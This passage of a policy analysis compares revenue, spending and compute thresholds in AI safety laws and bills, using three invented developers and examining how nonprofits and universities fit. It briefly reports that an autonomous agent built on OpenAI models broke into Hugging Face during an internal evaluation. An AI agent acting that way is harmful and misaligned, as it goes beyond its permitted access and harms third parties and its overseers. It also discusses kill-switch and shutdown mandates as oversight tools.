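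How much an audit achieves depends on the standard auditors apply. SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards, so an audit against them might show only that a developer kept weak promises. To address this, Newsom's experts proposed that the state set the baseline and also require independent testing. California has also passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

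An audit requirement gives a company with revenue near $500 million a stronger reason to stay below the threshold, because audits usually cost more than publishing documents and give outsiders a closer look at how a developer works. It also widens the difference in how the law treats A and B, since A must pay for an audit while B, which spends twice as much on development, can keep its records private.

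### The three invented developers under the state laws

The table compares New York's original test with the three states' current revenue test.

| Law | A | B | C if donations and grants count | C if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Large | Basic duties only | Large | Basic duties only |
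| Audits under Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

With $800 million in sales, A is well above the threshold, while B is far below it with $5 million. Counting interest on B's unspent capital would not change this, because B would need more than $12 billion earning 4% to make up the missing $495 million. Even if B's sales doubled every year, they would take seven years to pass $500 million, and B would not count as large until the year after that. Its $4 billion would run out long before then, so B could spend all of it on frontier models without having to publish a safety framework.

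C's gross revenue is $710 million under one reading and $10 million under the other. Neither figure is close to $500 million, so a small change to the threshold would not affect whether C meets it, but one sentence defining gross revenue would settle that question.

### South Korea counts users as well as revenue

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses company size for a narrower purpose. Foreign AI companies above certain thresholds that have no address or office in South Korea must appoint a representative there to deal with the government on their behalf.

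The Act's enforcement decree sets three thresholds, and reaching any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year.

At 1,450 won to the dollar, the thresholds are about $690 million in total revenue and $6.9 million in revenue from AI services. A exceeds the total revenue threshold. B's $5 million in sales is below both, so B needs a representative only if it has a million daily users in South Korea. If C's $10 million comes from AI services, C would need a representative even if its donations and grants did not count.

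The AI revenue threshold can be set low without covering every foreign company that experiments with AI. The user threshold can cover a developer that gives its model away. Both suit a government that wants a contact for services its citizens use, but neither is a good measure of danger. A simple chatbot with a million users can be less dangerous than B's most powerful model, even if that model has no users outside the company. For its safety duties on the most powerful models, the South Korean decree uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

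## Since June 2026: federal proposals that combine revenue with spending

In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a federal law with the same $500 million revenue threshold as the California and New York laws. Seven weeks later they replaced the threshold with a test that a developer meets only if both its revenue and its development spending are large enough. Anthropic has proposed a test under which either is enough.

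### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June. It defined a large frontier developer as one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, had exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) expected this definition to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

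The draft also had a second, lower revenue threshold, which SB 53 lacks. An organisation that trained a frontier model counted as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million in the previous year. B, with $5 million, would have had none of a frontier developer's duties. C would have had none if only its sales counted as revenue, but all the duties of a large developer if its donations and grants counted too.

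### A joint test over 36 months

Obernolte and Trahan then moved the rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July. The bill has no minimum revenue for frontier developers, so anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, has some duties. Two higher tiers depend on what the developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the preceding 36 months, and a developer must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to enter a tier.

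| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | Development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The $50 million revenue figure is unchanged from June, but it is now a total for three years. That averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' threshold, so spending mostly determines which developers are covered. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praises the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" and does not mention revenue.

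A developer can also meet the $1 billion spending threshold while spending well under $1 billion a year. With a steady budget, it meets the threshold by spending about $333 million a year over three years. If its budget doubles every year, it meets the threshold once the latest year's spending is about $571 million.

### What counts as development spending

The U.S. House text defines AI-related development expenditures as "amounts paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce" that are "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". The phrase about commerce reflects the limits of Congress's constitutional powers and should exclude very little of an AI company's spending.

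The word "attributable" is likely to be harder to apply, because the bill has no rule for dividing shared costs. If a developer pays $900 million for a data centre and uses 40% of it for research and the rest to serve customers, about $360 million is presumably development spending.

The definition covers all artificial intelligence, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law counted only research aimed at general-purpose models. A carmaker that spent $2 billion on driver-assistance software would therefore become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. The revenue threshold would not exempt it, because income from selling cars counts toward that threshold.

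The bill also counts spending on safety, although Casper and colleagues would exclude work done only to reduce risks. A developer $20 million short of the $1 billion threshold could therefore cross it by buying better protection for its model's weights. Few developers will ever be that close, and it would be odd to go without security to avoid an audit, but the bill still gives developers near the threshold a reason to spend less on safety.

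### The monthly calculation

A developer recalculates both totals on the first day of each month. Suppose A had started from nothing on 1 January 2027, earning about $67 million a month and spending $50 million. It would pass the revenue threshold in its first month and reach $1 billion in spending at the end of August 2028. If it had begun training a frontier model by then, it would become large on 1 September 2028 and have at least 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Under SB 53, A would have become large eight months earlier, because its 2027 revenue was $800 million.

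A developer can also drop out of a tier overnight. A company with ample revenue might spend $700 million on one project in March 2027 and $10 million in every other month. Its 36-month total would be $1.05 billion as long as the period included March 2027. On 1 April 2030, the period would no longer include that month, the total would drop to $360 million, and the company would no longer be large, even if customers still used the model it built with the money.

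### The gap in the affiliate rule

The June draft and the July bill define affiliates in the same words, which mention only control "through an intermediary". American securities law usually covers direct control as well, so the omission is probably a drafting error.

Read literally, the bill would count an owner's revenue towards B's total only if it owned B indirectly. If a company with $10 billion in revenue owned B directly, B would stay below the $50 million threshold, but the company's revenue would count if it put a holding company between itself and B. A court might well refuse to read the bill this way, but a developer with a lot to lose from an audit could argue for it. Adding the words "directly or" would make the revenue count in both cases.

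### What each tier must do

Developers in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | A report with each new or substantially modified model | A safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Edited versions of outside assessments |
| Outside checks | None | A yearly audit of whether it follows its framework | Continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |
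| Reports to the Department of Commerce | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Risks from using its models internally, normally every three months | Its response to each assessment |
| Registration | None | Yearly, with a fee and the names of major owners | Same as large |

Very large developers would have to hire a federally licensed assessor, who would consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer therefore could not pass just by following a weak framework of its own. In the tier below, an auditor would check only whether the developer follows its own framework, although the federal minimum requirements would limit how weak that framework could be.

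The lowest tier is stricter than the equivalent tier in SB 53. B would have to report the theft of its model's weights even if the theft harmed nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, and that the sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The government could fine B up to $1 million a day for failing to report, whereas SB 53 has no fines for smaller developers.

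Emergency orders would also apply to developers of every size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

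However, the Secretary would know much less about B than about A, because B would not need a safety framework, an audit or quarterly reports on internal use. B would have to publish a report with a new model, but if it had no framework, the report would not have to describe any risk assessments. Officials could stop B's model in an emergency, but they might not learn of the danger until an incident occurred.

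### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The Under Secretary must consider inflation and improvements in algorithms and hardware, among other factors. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold, while better algorithms and hardware can be a reason to lower it, because they make dangerous models cheaper to build. If a model that costs $1 billion to develop in 2027 costs $300 million in 2030, a company could build it and stay below the large tier. Only Congress could then lower the threshold to cover that company.

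As Arnold and Bernardo recommended, the restriction reassures companies that an agency will not gradually extend the law to them. Congress could have offered nearly the same reassurance by letting the agency lower the threshold, but not below a fixed minimum such as $500 million in spending.

### A, B and C over three years

Over 36 months, A earns $2.4 billion and spends $1.8 billion on development, so it is a large frontier developer. B spends $3.6 billion but earns $15 million from sales, which is $35 million short of the revenue threshold, so it stays in the lowest tier. C spends $1.95 billion and is large if donations and grants count as revenue, which brings its total to $2.13 billion. Otherwise its revenue is $30 million and it is in the lowest tier. None of the three is close to the very large tier.

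B stays below the threshold only if interest is not counted. If B began the period with $4 billion and earned 4% on the unspent balance, it would receive roughly $265 million in interest over three years, more than five times the threshold. Interest could therefore change the result here, although it could not under the state laws. The Department of Labor's letter on the animal shelter is some precedent for counting it.

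### Anthropic's alternative test

Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 and has also drafted a bill, the AEGIS Act. The company's proposal reportedly covers developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. Anthropic gave the same spending figure as an example in 2025. The revenue figure is five times as high as it was then and now matches the states' threshold.

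This test covers A through its revenue and B through its spending. C spends $650 million a year, so it is covered only if donations and grants count as revenue. It is harder to argue that they do under a law that measures "AI revenue" than under one that measures "gross revenue", because a donation to a laboratory is not clearly a payment for AI. Anthropic itself would be covered either way, and the test would extend the same duties to competitors that have raised a lot of money but sold little.

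Part of the difference between this proposal and the FRONTIER Act comes from the thresholds. If Congress kept the Act's thresholds but required a developer to meet only one of them, all three invented developers would be large, because each spends more than $1 billion over three years. C's donations would not affect its classification.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a different joint test on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill also directs the department to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or limiting users' access to it (U.S. House of Representatives,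 *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the computing used to train a system must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the department would update the definitions every year.

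The training cost threshold is the same as the one in SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed. The revenue threshold is new because it counts only what the system itself earns. It may work badly for companies that replace their models often. For example, a model released in March 2027 has no revenue from 2026, and by 2028, when its 2027 revenue would count, its developer may have withdrawn it. The threshold makes more sense if officials treat successive versions of a product as one system.

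None of the invented developers would have to maintain a kill switch. B's training run costs $120 million, but its sales are far too low. A and C spend too little on training, at $60 million and $65 million.

| Test | A | B | C if donations and grants count | C if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft: $500 million in revenue, with a $50 million minimum for any duties | Large | No duties | Large | No duties |
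| FRONTIER Act: revenue and spending | Large | Lowest tier | Large | Lowest tier |
| FRONTIER Act's thresholds, with either enough | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| Anthropic's proposal: revenue or spending | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act: training cost and revenue from the system | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The table counts only sales as B's revenue.

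### The case for a revenue floor, and the case against it

The FRONTIER Act's $50 million floor affects only developers that have spent at least $1 billion in three years. Appenzeller and Perault's argument about the burden on start-ups is weak here because the spending threshold already protects small companies.

A better argument is that a developer with few sales probably has few users, so fewer people can misuse its models. This is often true, but not of developers that give their models away, and it does not apply to dangers that arise before release. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began in an internal OpenAI evaluation with a model the company had not released. OpenAI has plenty of revenue from other products, but a laboratory with no products could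 run the same kind of test.

Supporters of the floor could also argue that it only delays regulation, because investors eventually want sales. The delay is shorter than under the state laws. If B's sales doubled every year from $5 million, it would pass the federal floor about halfway through its fourth year, several years before it would count as large under SB 53. But by the time it passed the federal floor, B would have spent its $4 billion.

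A developer can also stay under a low floor without giving up much revenue. A company that keeps its sales below $500 million a year to avoid regulation gives up a substantial business, but B could keep its sales at $16 million a year and lose very little compared with its $1.2 billion budget. B could also let a corporate partner buy shares and use B's models for free, although an accountant might count part of the share price as a sale.

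The revenue floor also does not make the law easier to enforce. Revenue is simpler to check than development spending, but under a joint test the government must establish both before it can treat a developer as large. Under an alternative test, where either figure is enough, it could rely on whichever was clearer.

The main weakness of an alternative test is that it can cover companies that are barely involved in AI. For example, if a test required either $500 million in total revenue or $1 billion in spending, a supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales that spent $150 million on a single frontier model would count as a leading developer. The chain would not count as one under the FRONTIER Act, nor would it under Anthropic's proposal as long as it earned little from AI.

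Using spending alone is the simplest way to cover B and leave out the supermarket. It also fits Franklin's description of the bill, so the sponsors could delete the $50 million floor without giving up anything they say they want from the size test. Letting developers also qualify through AI revenue above a threshold would add those that build cheaply by learning from the leaders and then sell widely. They are worth covering because a cheap model with many users can do as much harm as an expensive one.

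### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) says Congress is scheduled to adjourn before Christmas. Bills lapse if they have not passed both chambers before the Congress ends. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but they receive new numbers and go back to committee.

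In July, the House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House could vote in December on a package that included the bill (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The eleven bills that cleared committee contain most of the rest of the June draft.

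In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte said House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before 3 January. The Russian newspaper said the bill would set up a federal centre for AI standards, which was in the June draft but is not in the FRONTIER Act, so he may have meant the wider package. Even if the House passed the FRONTIER Act in time, the Senate would have to pass the same text within days.

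The two sponsors may also stop working together on the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on frontier safety reports, audits and incidents. It targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a version that would displace only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The reported changes also include more incident reporting and new audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but not a new size test.

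This dispute matters for B. If federal law exempted B from the heavier duties and stopped states from adding their own, California could not impose such duties on B by changing its definition of a large developer. Under Trahan's version, it probably could.

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If the bill has to be reintroduced in January, he will have more influence, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

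Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count. They will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts new bills on frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

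## How the tests treat developers funded by grants and donations

SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all use "gross revenues" to decide which developers are large, but none of them defines the term. This hardly matters for a company that earns its income from subscriptions. But C has $10 million in sales and $700 million in donations and grants, so whether donations and grants count as gross revenues determines whether it must publish a safety framework and, in Illinois and under the federal bill, pay for an audit.

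### Which organisations count as developers

Being a nonprofit does not exempt C from these laws. The amended RAISE Act applies to any "person", and the New York State Senate's text defines the word with a list that includes corporations, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has nearly the same list. SB 53 also applies to a "person" but does not define the word, according to the definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A nonprofit corporation is a person in ordinary legal usage, so the omission makes no difference to C.

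The FRONTIER Act covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A nonprofit could argue that charity is not commerce, but in 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a Maine town about a nonprofit summer camp.

It is less clear whether the laws cover public bodies. The New York and Illinois laws list nongovernmental organisations among the organisations they cover, so they probably exclude state universities and government laboratories. Read literally, they also exclude a foreign government's institute. In 2006, the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under a law against false claims, but that independently run charter schools were. A court might likewise find that a public university is not a "person" under SB 53. The term "entity" in the federal bill is broad enough to include a public university, although courts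 usually expect Congress to be explicit when it regulates a state's own institutions.

| Text | Nonprofit laboratory | Private university | Public university |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| RAISE Act | Yes | Not for academic research, if in New York | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

### Sales only, or all income

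On the narrow reading, gross revenue is what customers pay. The main American accounting standard on revenue covers contracts with customers, and a donor who gets nothing in return is not a customer. The U.S. Department of Labor left donations out when it applied a size test to charities. The history of SB 53 also gives this reading some support, because legislators wanted to spare "smaller companies" and seem to have been thinking about businesses throughout. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the lower tier as developers that "make less than $500 million", a phrase that suits earnings better than gifts.

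Read broadly, "gross revenue" means all income before costs, including grants and donations. Under American accounting rules, nonprofits record gifts as "contribution revenue", and the revenue page of a charity's federal tax return begins with contributions and grants. California's audit law for charities uses "gross revenue" in a way that makes sense only if grants count. SB 53 also directs the state to keep its definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers, and a laboratory with an income of $710 million a year is well resourced wherever the money comes from.

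The definitions of "person" in New York and Illinois slightly support the broad reading. If legislators meant to include nongovernmental organisations, they presumably wanted a size test that works for them. This argument is limited, because some nonprofits have large sales, and the rest would still have the lower tier's duties.

The best evidence of how the federal bill treats donor-funded developers is its purpose. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". It would be strange if a developer that spent $1.95 billion in three years fell outside those tiers because its money came from donors.

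No court or regulator appears to have decided between the two readings. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect only in January 2027, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and no nonprofit is known to have trained a model large enough to raise the question under SB 53. Law firms' guides do not clarify the question much. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) repeats the $500 million figure without explaining what goes into it. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026) does the same for Illinois, and describes the developers the law affects as "AI companies".

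The broad reading seems stronger, particularly in California, but C could not be confident of it. C would be safest behaving as a large developer. If it wrongly assumed that it was not one, it could be fined up to $1 million for each violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York or Illinois.

### A large grant that arrives over several years

If donations count, a developer has to decide which year to count them in. An unconditional pledge counts in full when the donor makes it, while a conditional one counts only as the developer meets the conditions. Private pledges are often unconditional, but federal research grants usually require the developer to spend the money on approved costs first.

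Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million a year in sales and receives a $1.6 billion grant to spend evenly over four years. The table leaves out the discount that accountants apply to later payments.

| Type of grant | Revenue in years 1 to 4 ($ million) | When the states would class the developer as large |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1,620, 20, 20, 20 | Year 2 only |
| Yearly conditions | 420, 420, 420, 420 | Never |

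The laboratory does the same work in both cases. With an unconditional grant, it would have to write a safety framework for one year and could withdraw it the next, when it had spent or was about to spend three quarters of the grant on new models. Illinois would also give it 90 days to hire an auditor, whom it might need only once.

The result is worse for an endowment. A $600 million gift that the laboratory must invest and keep would push it over the states' threshold but, at 4%, provide only $24 million a year to spend. British charity law avoids this by leaving such gifts out of gross income when the charity receives them.

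The FRONTIER Act handles the four-year grant better. Spending $400 million a year on development, the laboratory would reach $1 billion after 30 months. Its sales alone would pass the $50 million revenue floor a month later, so it would count as large in its third year regardless of how a court classified the grant.

### Free computing time

Nonprofits often receive computing power instead of money. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that began as a volunteer group, trained its best-known model on machines provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. SB 53 plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would give more researchers access to computing power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the University of California may accept private donations for CalCompute if it hosts the cluster.

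If C's donors stopped giving it $400 million a year in cash for computing and instead let it use machines worth $400 million, the laboratory would train the same models, but its figures would change.

| Measure ($ million) | C pays for computing | C uses machines for free |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue, sales only | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly revenue on the federal tax return | 710 | 310 |
| Yearly revenue in audited accounts | 710 | 710 |
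| Development spending "paid or incurred", 36 months | 1,950 | 750 |

The tax return and the accounts differ because only the accounts include the free use of equipment. If a donor gave C the machines outright, both would report the gift as income. So even if every law counted "all income", C could be above or below $500 million depending on which document the regulator used.

Under the FRONTIER Act, C would probably not count as large, because a laboratory normally incurs an amount by becoming liable to pay it. The government could answer that C's accounts show a computing expense of $400 million and an equal gift as income. That argument is weaker, because the bill requires developers to ignore how their accounts treat an amount, which implies that there was an amount to pay. Similarly, if a cloud company charged C a fifth of the usual price, only that fifth would count.

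Ball, who proposed a spending test with Ramakrishnan in 2025, has also drafted a federal statute with different wording. It counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures", meaning spending recorded under standard American accounting rules. Free computing would usually qualify, so C's total would be $1.95 billion either way. The draft also counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. This avoids dividing every shared bill, but spending on a data centre used for research 45% of the time might not count at all.

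### Universities and public institutes

A university laboratory is usually part of the university, so a revenue test would count the whole institution's revenue. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, patients, research grants and its endowment. If 30 of its researchers trained a frontier model on borrowed machines, SB 53 would put Stanford in the same tier as Google. Stanford would stay in that tier even if the test counted only sales, because students and patients pay for services. C could be in the lower tier even though it spends far more on AI.

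Spending is a more sensible measure here than revenue. A university would need to spend about $333 million a year on AI development to pass the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Its hospital fees alone would put it over the revenue floor, but they would not make it a large developer under the spending test.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no equivalent exemption. Cornell would qualify, but Stanford apparently would not, even for a research model that it made available to New Yorkers. An earlier version published by the New York State Senate did not mention location. If Cornell sold access to a model, the sales would probably fall outside "academic research", although officials might struggle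 to separate the commercial model from the research that produced it.

The same clause exempts the Empire AI consortium, a group of New York research institutions that shares a computing centre paid for with state and private money. The exemption covers only the consortium itself, so an independent nonprofit that rented or borrowed the consortium's computers would still have a developer's duties.

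ETH Zurich, one of the Swiss institutions behind the open language model Apertus, has an income of close to 2 billion francs a year. Most of it comes from the federal government, and tuition fees are low, so the university's revenue may be below $500 million on the narrow reading, though it is well above that on the broad one. The issue might never arise in New York and Illinois, because ETH Zurich is a public institution.

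### Nonprofits that control companies

OpenAI is an example of a nonprofit with a commercial business. After its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells its models, and kept the power to appoint the company's board. OpenAI Group has enough revenue to count as large under every state law, and the Foundation's nonprofit status does not change that. If the Foundation trained a frontier model of its own, SB 53 would add the company's revenue to the Foundation's, so the Foundation would count as large too.

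Under the FRONTIER Act, the gap in the affiliate rule could prevent the Foundation's and the company's figures from being added together if the Foundation controls the company directly. The gap also affects emergency orders, which bind a developer's affiliates. A parent that isn't an affiliate under the definition would be bound only if it knew about the order and took part in the prohibited work.

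The state laws do not define control, which is a problem for nonprofits because they have no shareholders. Ball's draft defines it as holding at least 25% of the votes, having the right to appoint most of the governing body, or having some other controlling influence. The second test fits a charity much better than one based on shares. Suppose a billionaire appoints most of C's board and also owns a retailer with $10 billion in sales. C and the retailer are under common control, so C would be large under SB 53 even if none of its donations counted. If the billionaire instead gave C $700 million a year but had no say over the board, the retailer's sales would not count.

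The disclosure rules also rely on ownership. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require large developers that are not publicly traded to name anyone who owns 5% or more of them. Nobody owns C, so it could file a complete statement without naming the two or three donors who pay for nearly everything it does. Legislators could fix this by requiring a nonprofit to name anyone who provides more than 5% of its income or computing power.

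### How far real nonprofits are from the thresholds

A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens (pieces of text or other data) it learns from, and then by six:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6.3×10^24 operations. The table applies the same formula to large models that nonprofit or publicly funded developers released by the end of 2025. The results are approximate, and later models may be larger.

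| Developer | Main funding | Model | Operations | Times below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Public universities and a national supercomputer | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3×10^24 | 16 |
| Beijing Academy of AI | City and national government support | Emu3.5, 34 billion | 2×10^24 or more | Up to 50 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Paul Allen's fortune, federal grants, Nvidia | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 1.2×10^24 | About 90 |
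| EleutherAI | Donations and free computing | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6×10^22 | About 1,800 |
| LawZero | Donations | No large model | – | – |

The Allen Institute has also fine-tuned a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta said the original training took about 4×10^25 operations, so the fine-tuned model was below the American threshold even with Meta's training counted.

None of these organisations appears close to the states' revenue threshold on its AI funding alone. In August 2025 the Allen Institute announced $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for a five-year project, with part of Nvidia's share in hardware and software. Even if it all counted in one year, that would be less than a third of the states' $500 million threshold. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI, began in 2025 with about $30 million.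 That is 6% of the states' threshold and 3% of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold. It is also below the bill's $50 million revenue floor, even if every donation counts as revenue. The Beijing academy's budget is harder to compare, but its spending seems modest, judging by its published models. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier, 2×10^24 operations cost less than $3 million.

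Apertus is closest to the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A successor trained with 60% more compute would pass it, and its developers would have the duties for systemic-risk models if they released it in the EU. The American threshold of 10^26 is further off, but the second successor would pass it if each new model used five times the compute of the last.

A run of that size costs about $139 million under the same assumptions. At the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, final runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute, so the full research bill would be $600 million to $1.4 billion. Few donors could pay that, though a government could. A nonprofit could spend much less by building on models and data that others have released, and might then train a frontier model without reaching any of the spending thresholds.

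OpenAI was a donation-funded laboratory from 2015 to 2019. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but by OpenAI's account the nonprofit received only about $130 million. If the pledges had been unconditional, accountants could have recorded most of the $1 billion in 2015, before OpenAI had trained anything important.

With the money it did receive, it would have stayed well below $500 million a year and $1 billion in three years, but it would probably have passed the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue floor if donations counted. One of its largest training projects, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had used roughly 7×10^22 operations by 2019. That is about 1,500 times less than 10^26, and a system for a single game would also not have been a general-purpose model.

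In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, because its leaders did not think donations would pay for the computing power they wanted. This suggests that nonprofit developers of frontier models will remain rare. OpenAI's history also shows that a small nonprofit can become a leading developer within a few years, and that it may change its legal form as it grows.

### How legislators could fix the tests

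The simplest fix would be to define gross revenue, which could mean "income from all sources, including donations, grants and public funding, but not capital from owners or lenders". C would then know whether it counted as large. Averaging revenue over three years would reduce the effect of a single pledge, and excluding endowments would keep a laboratory from counting as large because of a gift it cannot spend. None of these changes would help with a university, whose total income has little to do with its AI research.

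A spending test avoids the argument about how to classify donations. It would cover C and leave out the university laboratory, and it would also cover companies that have investors but no sales. It would miss free computing unless legislators valued it at market prices, as SB 1047 did. Market prices are uncertain, but an estimate that is wrong by a third is much better than counting $400 million of computing as zero, and accountants already make such estimates for charities. Using market prices would also stop investors from keeping a company below a threshold by supplying machines instead of cash.

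The table compares these options, assuming that each laboratory has trained a frontier model. The university has $5 billion in total revenue and spends $40 million a year on AI. The spending threshold is $1 billion over 36 months.

| Test | C, paying for computing | C, with free computing | University laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales above $500 million | Not large | Not large | Large if fees and other sales exceed $500 million |
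| Yearly income from all sources above $500 million | Large | Depends whether gifts in kind count | Large |
| Spending, as paid | Large | Not large | Not large |
| Spending, with free computing at market price | Large | Large | Not large |

The last test rightly puts the two versions of C in the same tier, because they do the same work. It also reduces the need for an academic exemption. New York's exemption protects students and researchers from paperwork, and academic work helps outsiders check what companies claim about their models. But the exemption also removes the duty to report a critical safety incident, and an escaped model is just as dangerous if it was trained at a university. A better exemption would excuse universities that spend less than a certain amount from the framework and audit requirements, but still require them to report incidents.

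Legislators could also let a regulator designate a developer as large when the formula gives an odd result. The European Commission can already do something similar for individual models. Designation could cover a nonprofit that built a dangerous model cheaply, which no dollar threshold can do. The objections are that officials could use this power against laboratories they dislike, and that a nonprofit could not plan for duties that depend on an official's judgement. California's legislators would not even let the attorney general adjust SB 53's definition. A power limited to developers that have trained a frontier model, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would be easier to defend.

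### Whether nonprofits should have the same duties

One argument for treating nonprofits and companies equally is that stolen model weights are just as useful to thieves whichever of them developed the model. Nonprofits are also more likely to publish their weights, and no developer can recall copies that others have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this by giving the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report. Equal duties would also remove a reason to put risky research in a charity and sales in a separate company.

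Some nonprofits may face less pressure to release products early because they have no shareholders, and supporters of lighter treatment can cite this in its favor. But donors and governments also want results, and OpenAI was competing with Google while it was still a nonprofit. Supporters can also point out that compliance costs come out of money given for research or public benefit. A cost of $5 million a year would be less than 1% of C's development budget. It would be a sixth of the launch funding of a laboratory the size of LawZero, but a laboratory that small would fall below the threshold of any reasonable size test.

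A better argument is that the Allen Institute and the Swiss team publish their training data and code as well as their models, so outsiders can already learn more about these models than SB 53 would make a company reveal. A legislature could accept these publications in place of a required report where they cover the same information. But the publications do not normally include an assessment of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and researchers need to finish that assessment before they publish the weights.

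## Which frontier companies each test covers in late 2026
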